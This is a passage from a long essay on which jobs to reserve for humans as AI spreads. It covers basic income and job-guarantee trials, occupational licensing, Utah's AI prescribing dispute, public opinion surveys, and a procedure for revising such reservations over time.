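| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 9,900 | 7,000 | $2,020 | $2,857 |
| 3 | 9,703 | 3,430 | $2,061 | $5,831 |
| 5 | 9,510 | 1,681 | $2,103 | $11,898 |

Demand for software that customers can download without a long contract might leak abroad much faster, within months. Exporters would fare even worse, because their foreign customers have no reason to pay the added cost of the country's rule. Nursing isn't completely protected either, since a hospital could buy remote monitoring or a telephone advice line from abroad.

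Taxis are about as local as nursing, but a city is much smaller than a country, so a company could serve the suburbs without monitors and leave the city to its human drivers. Lorries are more exposed to relocation, because a haulage firm can move its depot across a city or state boundary and still deliver to the same shops.

### What a costing can't settle

The method works badly for something like a human jury. A government can calculate what juries cost in court time and lost work, but it can't find their value by asking defendants what they would pay, because a rich defendant would offer more than a poor one without having a stronger claim to a jury. The last step fails completely, since paying jurors to stay at home does nothing for the person on trial. A costing can still help a government choose between ways of honouring the same right, or see how else it could spend the money to help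 defendants.

The other common objection is that a costing based on today's AI will be out of date within a year. Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Nine months later, the total had more than doubled. Waymo's estimate of the reduction in serious crashes has changed more slowly, from 92% in an earlier update to 95% now. But the cost of the cars, the roads they can use and the number of competing companies could all change before a rule takes effect.

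A city can deal with this by publishing both its answer and the point at which that answer would change. In the taxi example, monitors might prevent half of all crash harm. If so, requiring them is cheaper than paying them directly only while the AI causes at least two thirds as much harm per mile as human drivers. Anyone with a company's latest crash data could then check whether the monitors were still worth their cost.

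## Providing income and purpose beyond the reserved roles

A city that rejects a rule for safety monitors can pay its drivers instead. A country where AI does most of the work would have to support most of its workforce in a similar way, because few people work in the roles that there is good reason to reserve for humans. The table gives rough U.S. numbers, rounded from mid-2020s employment statistics.

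| Work | People employed (millions) |
|---|---|
| Care: nurses, doctors, care aides, childcare workers, therapists, social workers | 13 |
| Teaching, from preschool to university, including assistants | 8 |
| Courts: judges and lawyers | 0.9 |
| Performance and professional sport | 0.4 |
| Clergy | 0.3 |
| Full-time politics | 0.1 |
| Total | 22.7 |
| Everyone in work | 163 |

These jobs make up about 14% of employment. If the country reserved all of them, about 140 million workers would still not have one. The count is generous, since it includes lawyers who only draft contracts. The share would fall to 7% if AI did half the work in each job and employment fell to match, or rise to 22% if an older and richer population doubled the number of carers. Even the nearly 50 million people whom Imas counts in relational work make up only about 31% of employment, and that assumes customers keep paying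 for their work.

Some people without reserved roles may still find work, but perhaps not at a wage they can live on. They would need another source of income and would also lose whatever else their old jobs had given them, such as a sense of purpose.

### What a job supplies besides pay

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian factory town whose only large employer had closed. Jahoda later distinguished a job's manifest function, paying a wage, from its latent functions, which people rarely have in mind when they apply. These are to structure the day, bring people into contact with others outside the family, involve them in a shared aim, give them a recognised status and keep them active.

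None of these requires a wage. School structures a child's day, choir members share an aim, and a volunteer lifeboat crew has more status than most employees. But a job provides all five together, even to people who would never join a voluntary group, and someone notices if they don't turn up.

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) compares losing a job with retiring. People who lose their jobs tend to suffer worse mental and physical health, withdraw from friends and have more trouble at home, whereas people who retire become happier on average. Korinek and Juelfs think this is partly because retired people have a respected place in society and customs to support them. It is unclear how much of this benefit would carry over to a 22-year-old who has never had a job and can't look back on forty years of work as a pensioner can.

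### What people did with $1,000 a month

Sam Altman has long thought that AI might make some form of basic income necessary. OpenAI paid $24 million of the nearly $40 million that the research group OpenResearch gave away in a trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. For three years, 1,000 low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month, enough to raise the average household's income by about 40%. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

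The people who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,800 a year lower. They used the extra time mostly for leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in childcare, exercise or self-improvement. They were more interested in starting a business but not significantly more likely to start one. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

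Jesús Gerena, who runs a charity that manages similar schemes, objects to the many reports that the money made people "less productive" (Gerena, 2024, *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*). If the aim is a good life with less work, an extra hour with friends is not a failure. The fading gain in well-being is more worrying, but it doesn't show that people need jobs to be happy, because 58% of participants were employed, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database of employment research.

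Other American trials have had mixed results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, found 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025, of which 30 had assigned people at random and published results on employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across those 30, but fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four of them that paid at least 500 people. The large trials are the better guide, because half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer, and the pilots whose losses could be calculated lost track of an average of 37% of their participants.

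### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

In 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a job to every resident of Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the scheme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly picked one of each pair to start four months before the other. Some took subsidised jobs with private employers. Most of the others worked for a new social enterprise that restored furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Nobody refused an offer, although they could have done so without losing benefits.

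Kasy and Lehner surveyed both groups while the second was still waiting. The early group had €392 a month more, a rise of 44%. It scored 0.68, and the waiting group 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines Jahoda's latent functions with freedom from financial strain. Social recognition improved clearly. Time structure and shared purpose also improved, but chance could explain gains that small. Physical health didn't change significantly.

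Only 43 people answered these questions, but the gain seems to have lasted. A year later participants scored 0.65, compared with 0.52 for similar people in three other towns, though only 30% of the people approached in those towns replied. Short-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl did not rise, so there was no sign that the scheme had displaced other workers. Because wages partly replaced unemployment benefits, total spending per person rose by only 28%, from €850 to €1,092 a month.

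Participants gained both a job and more money, so the scheme can't show which of the two helped. Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated them in an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh, giving some Rohingya refugees weekly cash and offering others simple paid work for about the same amount. The work improved psychological well-being, but the cash alone did not. About two thirds of the workers were willing to continue without pay. But these refugees had almost nothing else to do, unlike a laid-off accountant in Ohio.

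### What carries over to an economy with little work

The fall in working hours may be the least important result of the trials, although people argue about it most. Someone who stops working today produces less and pays less tax, but society would lose little if AI could do the same work for almost nothing. The trials also can't show how many people would stop working if the payments were permanent, because giving up a good job for three years of payments is risky.

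The results on well-being are more relevant but harder to apply to a society where few people work. Unemployment is humiliating partly because most other adults have jobs. If most didn't, there would be less shame in it, and more friends would be free during the day. But the recognition that people gained in Marienthal may have come from rejoining the majority, and a scheme for 140 million people couldn't offer that in a country where hardly anyone worked. It would also have to find useful things for them to do. A town can probably find enough furniture for 62 people to restore, but perhaps not once robots can restore it better.

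### When to let work go

Korinek and Juelfs ask when it is best for people to stop working altogether. In their model, a person's well-being is:

u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ)

Here c is what she consumes, c₀ is the minimum she needs to survive, and ℓ is the share of her time she spends working. The function u measures the benefit of consumption above the minimum, and v the benefit of leisure. Her income is wℓ + T, where w is what she could produce if she worked all the time and T is income from other sources, such as shares or a state payment. If T is enough to live on, she should stop working when w falls to this level or below:

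v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

The numerator is the value of the first bit of leisure she would give up, and the denominator is the value of one more dollar. If u and v are both natural logarithms, the threshold is T − c₀. If she needs $10,000 a year to survive and gets $30,000 without working, the threshold is $20,000. Someone who could produce at most $15,000 should stop working, while someone who could produce $60,000 should work a third of the time. The second person should work less as her other income rises, and stop when it reaches $70,000.

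If a government counted everyone's welfare equally, it would let the least productive workers stop working first and pay them as much as everyone else. Many welfare systems do the opposite and require these people to look for work. The order changes when Korinek and Juelfs account for how much people enjoy their jobs. Someone who loves her work enough should then keep working even if it produces nothing of value to anyone else.

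They see a case for paying people to work only when people would otherwise stop too soon. People could do so because their work also benefits others, for instance through friendships or political stability, or because they underestimate how much they benefit themselves. Suppose an hour of work is worth $3 to other people and gives the worker $5 of daily structure that she overlooks. The right subsidy is $8 an hour. If her commute also costs other people $2 in traffic delays per hour worked, the right subsidy is $6.

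Nobody knows the real figures, and Korinek and Juelfs doubt that people would agree on them. During a transition, they would support jobs for those who want them, but they expect that society could eventually provide the same benefits more efficiently without work. That seems plausible for friendship and daily structure, but less so for political stability, because people who live on a state payment can't strike the way needed workers can.

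### Four ways to share the income

| Policy | Income | Latent functions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Paid to everyone | None directly, but it frees time | A new government can cut it |
| Job guarantee | A wage for anyone who takes a job | Most of them, if the work is worth doing | Useful work may run out |
| Shared ownership of capital | Grows with the profits of the companies owned | None directly | Slow to build up, and may hold the wrong companies |
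| Shorter hours | Falls unless hourly pay rises | Spread among more people | Too few hours to go round |

In 2022, Korinek and Juelfs calculated that a basic income of $1,000 a month for every American would use up nearly all federal revenue. They suggest starting with a smaller payment and linking it to the part of national income that doesn't come from labour. For example, a payment of $250 a month would quadruple to $1,000 if the economy doubled in size and the share of income that doesn't come from labour rose from 40% to 80%. Recipients could spend some of the money on human teachers and performers, so a basic income could also help keep other people in work.

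Imas worries about people depending on government payments, because then, he told Patel, "it really matters who's in power". He has the same worry about a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, although it would protect people as soon as it became law. He thinks owning shares is safer because people would have the same property rights as any other shareholder. But a portfolio takes years to produce much income, and someone has to choose the investments. Patel gives the example of a fund that holds shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic becomes worthless while an unknown robotics company takes over. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could also confiscate their shares, though cutting a payment would probably be easier.

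Trammell, in the same interview, separates what a government taxes from what it hands out. It could tax consumption broadly and use the money to buy shares for everyone, which he prefers to expropriating a company that happens to be famous. Korinek and Juelfs favour taxes on land, because a tax can't reduce the amount of land, and on pollution and other activities that harm third parties. Imas doubts that a land tax would raise enough. Much of the value of a house comes from being near other people, which may matter less when machines do the producing. But a land tax would raise more if AI's owners bid up the price of land for power stations and data centres.

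None of this helps a worker in Nigeria if only Americans receive the shares. Trammell suggests that poorer countries start buying into the AI supply chain now, through a state investment fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that giving everyone on Earth even $100 a year would have cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021.

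Shorter hours would spread the remaining jobs among more people, but only to a limited extent. If all 163 million American workers shared the 22.7 million jobs in the first table, each would work just over five hours a week. The country would have to train seven times as many nurses, and patients would keep seeing new ones. Cutting the work week from 40 hours to 32 is more realistic and would create about 5.7 million more jobs.

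### Parent, neighbour, citizen, player, student

Unpaid roles have no such limit, and some are arguably more necessary than most jobs. A small child wants her own father even if a machine reads stories better, and an old man may want a visit from his neighbour even if a sensor would notice sooner that he had fallen. Being a parent also structures the day more firmly than most jobs do, but the most demanding years end, and many people have no children.

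Civic duties could occupy more people than they do now. If every American adult spent two weeks a year on a jury, school board or citizens' panel, about 10 million people would be serving at any time, almost half the total number employed in the jobs in the first table. These roles bring status and contact with strangers, provided the panels have the power to decide something.

Players get structure from fixtures and students from terms, and an amateur footballer also has teammates who depend on him. The loss of work may discourage study more than sport, because many students put up with studying to get a job. Pensioners who take history courses show that some people would study anyway.

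The main weakness of unpaid roles is that people have to seek them out. A shy man gets colleagues by taking a job, but he may never walk into a club. Cash alone may not change that. The OpenResearch recipients spent their spare time mostly on leisure, though they had only an hour or two a week of it, which is hardly enough to take on a new role. A government could pay for halls, coaches and organisers as well as incomes. It would also have to monitor who took on the unpaid care, because women now do most of it.

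### Whether chosen difficulty can carry a life

In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that within a century people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week, mainly to satisfy an old habit. He thought the lasting problem would be how to use their freedom well, and he found it depressing how the rich of his day used theirs.

The philosopher John Danaher is more hopeful in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He accepts that machines may cut the link between people's efforts and what happens in the world, so that human achievements no longer matter much to anyone's health or wealth. But he thinks paid work is bad enough for many people that they should welcome its end, and he thinks they could find meaning in games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles.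 Korinek gave the Richmond Fed an everyday example. Farm work once kept people strong, and many people now go to the gym even though they don't need the muscles.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology can do everything better than people, including much of what they now do in their free time, such as learning or bringing up children. He thinks people could still enjoy themselves there and set goals that only their own effort can meet, such as climbing a mountain on foot.

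But people usually know when someone has invented a use for them. If a council pays a man to repair chairs and then quietly scraps them, he has a timetable, colleagues and something to do. Once he finds out, he loses the shared aim and probably his self-respect. The climber doesn't face this risk, because nobody told her that the climb was useful. This is a good reason to prefer games to pretend jobs, and it counts against a job guarantee once it has run out of useful work to offer.

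It also leaves a gap, because many people want others to need them, and a solitary climb can't provide that. Bostrom's best answer is that other people's wishes can make someone's effort necessary. If a woman wants her brother to write the song for her wedding, a better song by AI won't fulfill her wish. A team that has agreed to play without machines also needs its goalkeeper on Saturday. These needs are real, but they depend on having a relative or a team, and people who have neither may miss their jobs most.

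## Deciding who chooses, and when to revise the choice

In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults how much say they had over whether their doctor used AI. Of the 3,488 people surveyed, 54% answered "not too much" or "none", and 17% "a great deal" or "quite a bit". A patient can ask for a human doctor, but hospitals, insurers and lawmakers largely decide whether one is available.

### Whose interests each body hears

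| Who decides | Whose interests count most | Whose interests it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Buyers, in proportion to what they spend | People without money, and patients whose insurer pays |
| Professions | People who do the work now | Customers who can't afford them, and people who want to join |
| Legislatures | Voters and well-organised groups | Small groups, and people too young to vote |
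| Courts | The two sides in a case | Everyone else the ruling affects |
| Citizens' assemblies | A cross-section of people who have heard the evidence | People who can't spare several days |
| Local communities | People who live with the result | Outsiders, and members who disagree |

Courts depend on the cases and arguments that people bring to them. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI in Illinois, arguing that AI-assisted legal briefs amount to practising law without a licence. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, explains that a 1917 Illinois statute bans corporations from providing legal services, but that Nippon relied on an older one written for unlicensed individuals. The ruling may therefore depend on which statute Nippon's lawyers chose. Kalish also cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people who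 represent themselves. Most of those people have no part in this case, although they have a lot to lose.

Legislatures hear from more people, and only they can bind every competitor at once, as the two clinics needed. But an organised group can keep lobbying until it gets what it wants. By March, Colorado's legislature had postponed its AI law to June 2026 to rework it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). A delay can be sensible, but if nobody has written down what would count as success, the next version will probably favour whoever lobbied hardest.

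### When a profession reserves work for itself

Members of a profession know the most about its work and gain the most from reserving it for themselves. Capture occurs when a body that should protect the public protects its own members instead, and it can happen without dishonesty. For example, a doctor who has seen a bad drug interaction may overestimate the danger of letting AI prescribe, and she has no financial reason to question her estimate.

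*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studies occupations that some states license and others don't. It estimates that licensing raises average wages by 15% and reduces employment by 29%, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license*. For every $10 that licensing adds to the price, customers value the service about $8 more, which leaves them about $2 worse off. Workers bear 70% of the total loss, because higher wages make up for only 60% of what they give up to get a licence. But people who already have a licence have already met the requirements, so they still gain by keeping others out.

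These estimates reveal little about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses and whose mistakes can do more damage. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) points out that people who get bad legal help from a nonlawyer have fewer ways to seek a remedy, and that a missed deadline in a deportation case may be irreversible. These risks are a good reason for licensing, even when lawyers also profit from it.

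AI could make capture more lucrative. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licences can keep the price of a service high while the cost of providing it falls sharply. Suppose a prescription costs $80, AI can do the work for $2, and the law still requires a doctor's signature. If doctors offer no more signatures than before, the price can stay at $80 and they can keep most of the saving. One alternative in the same paper is a licence that makes its holder strictly liable for any AI work she signs. Professions sometimes limit their own gains. The New York State Bar Association told lawyers not to bill clients for time AI saved, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

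A dispute in Utah shows how hard it can be to separate self-interest from safety. In January 2026 an AI chatbot called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there, after state officials waived the laws that limit prescribing to licensed professionals. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the head of the medical licensing board and his colleagues learned about it from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to stop the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. None of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor. Doctors reviewed every order at first, but in July the company expected to end those reviews soon. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

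WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that Utah has since gone further and authorised AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the state's experiments.

The doctors had a financial interest in objecting, and the overseers lacked medical training, so neither group should have had the last word. But the doctors' objection is about the AI's ability, which Utah can test. Pharmacists could check several thousand renewals without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had approved them. The licensing board's objection would be much more credible if it said in advance what error rate it would accept. If it raised a new objection after every good result, the more likely explanation would be that it was serving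 doctors' interests.

### The liberal objection, and how a market also chooses

Many liberals think a government shouldn't favour one view of a good life over another. Some parents want their children to learn from a person, and others care only that they learn. A law reserving teaching for humans imposes the first group's view on the second. By the liberal principle, the government should let each family choose between a human teacher and an AI.

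The usual reply is that one family's choice can take away another's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town's school has human teachers and 120 pupils, one per family, and costs $900,000 a year to run, or $7,500 per pupil. Thirty families move to a cheaper AI school, which leaves each of them $1,000 better off. The other 90 would pay up to $9,000 each to keep their human teachers, but their share of the cost has risen to $10,000, so the school closes. The 30 families have gained $30,000 in total, and the other 90 have lost $1,500 each, or $135,000.

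So leaving the matter to the market isn't neutral, because it lets the 30 families decide for everyone. But that doesn't justify forcing them to stay. If each had gained $5,000 by leaving, together they would have gained more than the others lost. The school could offer a discount to families about to leave, but then every family would threaten to go. The argument against leaving it to the market is also weaker for roles that need few customers. A portrait painter can stay in business even if most people in town prefer AI portraits.

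The liberal objection is strongest against rules based on preference. It is much weaker against a defendant's right to a human judge, because that right protects him from the state and doesn't tell anyone else how to live.

### How Amish communities choose technology

Amish communities in North America decide together which technologies to use. Each church district, typically 20 to 40 families, has its own rules, called the Ordnung, which baptised men and women reaffirm or revise, usually twice a year. They consider what a device would do to the community as well as to its owner. Many districts forbid members to own cars, which could scatter families and weaken their ties to neighbours, but let them accept rides. Many keep telephones out of the house but allow a shared one in a hut nearby. Districts can revise a rule after seeing how a device affects them, and neighbouring districts often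 have different rules.

This shows that a group can restrict some uses of a technology without rejecting all of it. But Amish adults chose baptism and share a religion, whereas most people are born into their country. Dissent is also risky, since a community may shun a baptised member who breaks the rules. Only men can be ministers, and ministers have great influence. The Amish also rely on outsiders for hospitals and drivers. If a whole country refused AI medicine, its patients would have to go abroad for it. Local choice therefore suits a village school better than it suits medicine or defence.

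### What people say should stay human

In July 2026, researchers asked 5,154 American adults about using AI to decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision "without human supervision", and 45% to 54% wanted AI to have no role, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The researchers used an online panel rather than a random sample, and weighted the responses to match the population.

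People were more open to AI when the question told them to assume it was better, as in Friis and Riley's survey. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll that asked 1,397 randomly selected adults whom they would rely on to read medical scans "if it were proven" that AI was more accurate than a human. Most (81%) wanted both, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. Many probably assumed that two readers are better than one. The question didn't mention that a human might make the AI's readings less accurate, or what the human would cost.

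More than 73% of 2,122 adults told Johns Hopkins researchers that they wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices (The Independent, *Hate talking to AI customer support?*, 2026). In a May poll of 1,000 adults, 62.9% said they would trust only a human to adjust their medicines (Verasight, *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, 2026).

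Behaviour looks less cautious. In the Rutgers survey, 72% had used a major AI tool. In the Quinnipiac poll, 20% had used AI for medical advice, although 76% of respondents trusted its information only some of the time or hardly ever. These answers are compatible, because someone can ask an AI about a rash and still want a doctor to decide on the treatment. It is harder to know whether people who ask for a human would pay for one, though most of Abel and Johnson's readers would not.

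Survey results from outside the United States are more mixed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This may mostly reflect distrust of politicians, and trusting a chatbot's answers is different from wanting it to make laws. But 67% also used AI for emotional support at least monthly, whereas Friis and Riley's American respondents found AI therapists among the most repugnant uses of AI.

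Opinion can also move in either direction as people learn more. SSRS found that 42% of 1,007 Americans were open to AI in their own care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. In a Swiss citizens' assembly, by contrast, participants liked AI more after four days of discussion. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, received 734 replies and chose 40 people from the 177 who were willing and available. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the participants still did "not support AI making decisions in their place". They also proposed a label for human-made work and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

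Interested parties can capture assemblies too. A university's AI centre organised and helped to fund the Swiss one, and its professor gave the introductory talk. One of the 20 proposals asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named that university among the examples. Participants rated the organisers as highly neutral, and the proposal may have been a good one, but an outside organiser would have removed the doubt about the university's influence. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues for a global assembly independent of both AI companies and governments.

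AI companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a November 2025 forum where 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about medical and financial uses, but more open to them if users had to approve an action before it became final. That safeguard works only if users read what they approve. A month earlier, the lab had held a deliberation on Colorado's AI law and compared the 254 participants with 340 people in control groups (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*), which helps show whether the discussion itself changed people's minds.

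California instead invited every resident to join an online consultation. The most popular themes were making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). An open invitation is a good way to collect ideas, but it mainly attracts people who already care about the issue, so it is a poor guide to what everyone wants.

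### A procedure for revising the choice

A legislature can make a reservation easier to revise by doing four things when it passes the law.

1. State the ground for each part of the role: ability, price, preference or a right.
2. Give every part that doesn't rest on a right an expiry date.
3. Publish the measures that would end or extend it, before anyone knows the results.
4. Put whatever rests on a right in a protected core that is harder to change.

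For criminal sentencing, the law might look like this.

| Part of the role | Ground | Expiry | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a prisoner's release date | Ability | 2 years | AI makes fewer mistakes in an audit |
| Proposing the length of a sentence | Ability | 4 years | AI beats individual judges in two annual tests in a row |
| Agreeing that someone should go to prison | Right | None | Parliament votes for a change twice, with an election in between |

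Auditors can check release dates by counting errors, but they need a benchmark for sentence lengths, which have no right answer. For this benchmark, five experienced judges could agree on sentences for 300 past cases, taking as long as they liked. If individual judges differed from the panel by an average of seven months and AI by four, AI would pass. But the panel may have biases that AI would copy, so the auditors should also compare sentences for similar offenders from different groups.

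Requiring two passes in a row makes it less likely that an AI passes by luck. If an AI that was no better than the judges had a 10% chance of passing each annual test, it would have a 34% chance of passing at least once in four years, but only about a 3% chance of passing twice in a row.

If the AI passed, it could propose the length of each sentence, but nobody would go to prison unless a human judge agreed. In one case in ten, judges would decide the sentence before seeing the AI's proposal. This would keep them in practice, provide new evidence for the next review, and let the country return to human sentencing if the AI got worse.

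The law also has to cover the case where nobody runs the tests. If the reservation then lapsed, a ministry that wanted AI could get it by cutting the auditors' budget. If the reservation continued indefinitely, it could outlive its purpose, as the firemen's jobs on diesel locomotives did. A one-year extension followed by a recorded vote in parliament would avoid both problems.

No single body should control the whole procedure. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, supports citizens' assemblies but asks where they are particularly well suited. An assembly could advise on how much weight sentences should give to punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation, since judges have no special authority on that. It would be poorly suited to counting errors in release dates. Judges could suggest cases for the test, but neither they nor the company that sells the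 AI should mark it. Parliament would make the final decision, and the courts would enforce the protected core.

Even the core shouldn't be permanent, because people may one day decide that an AI can answer for a prison sentence, and they should be able to act on that. Holding an election between the two votes would give everyone who disagreed with the change a chance to vote out the politicians who supported it.
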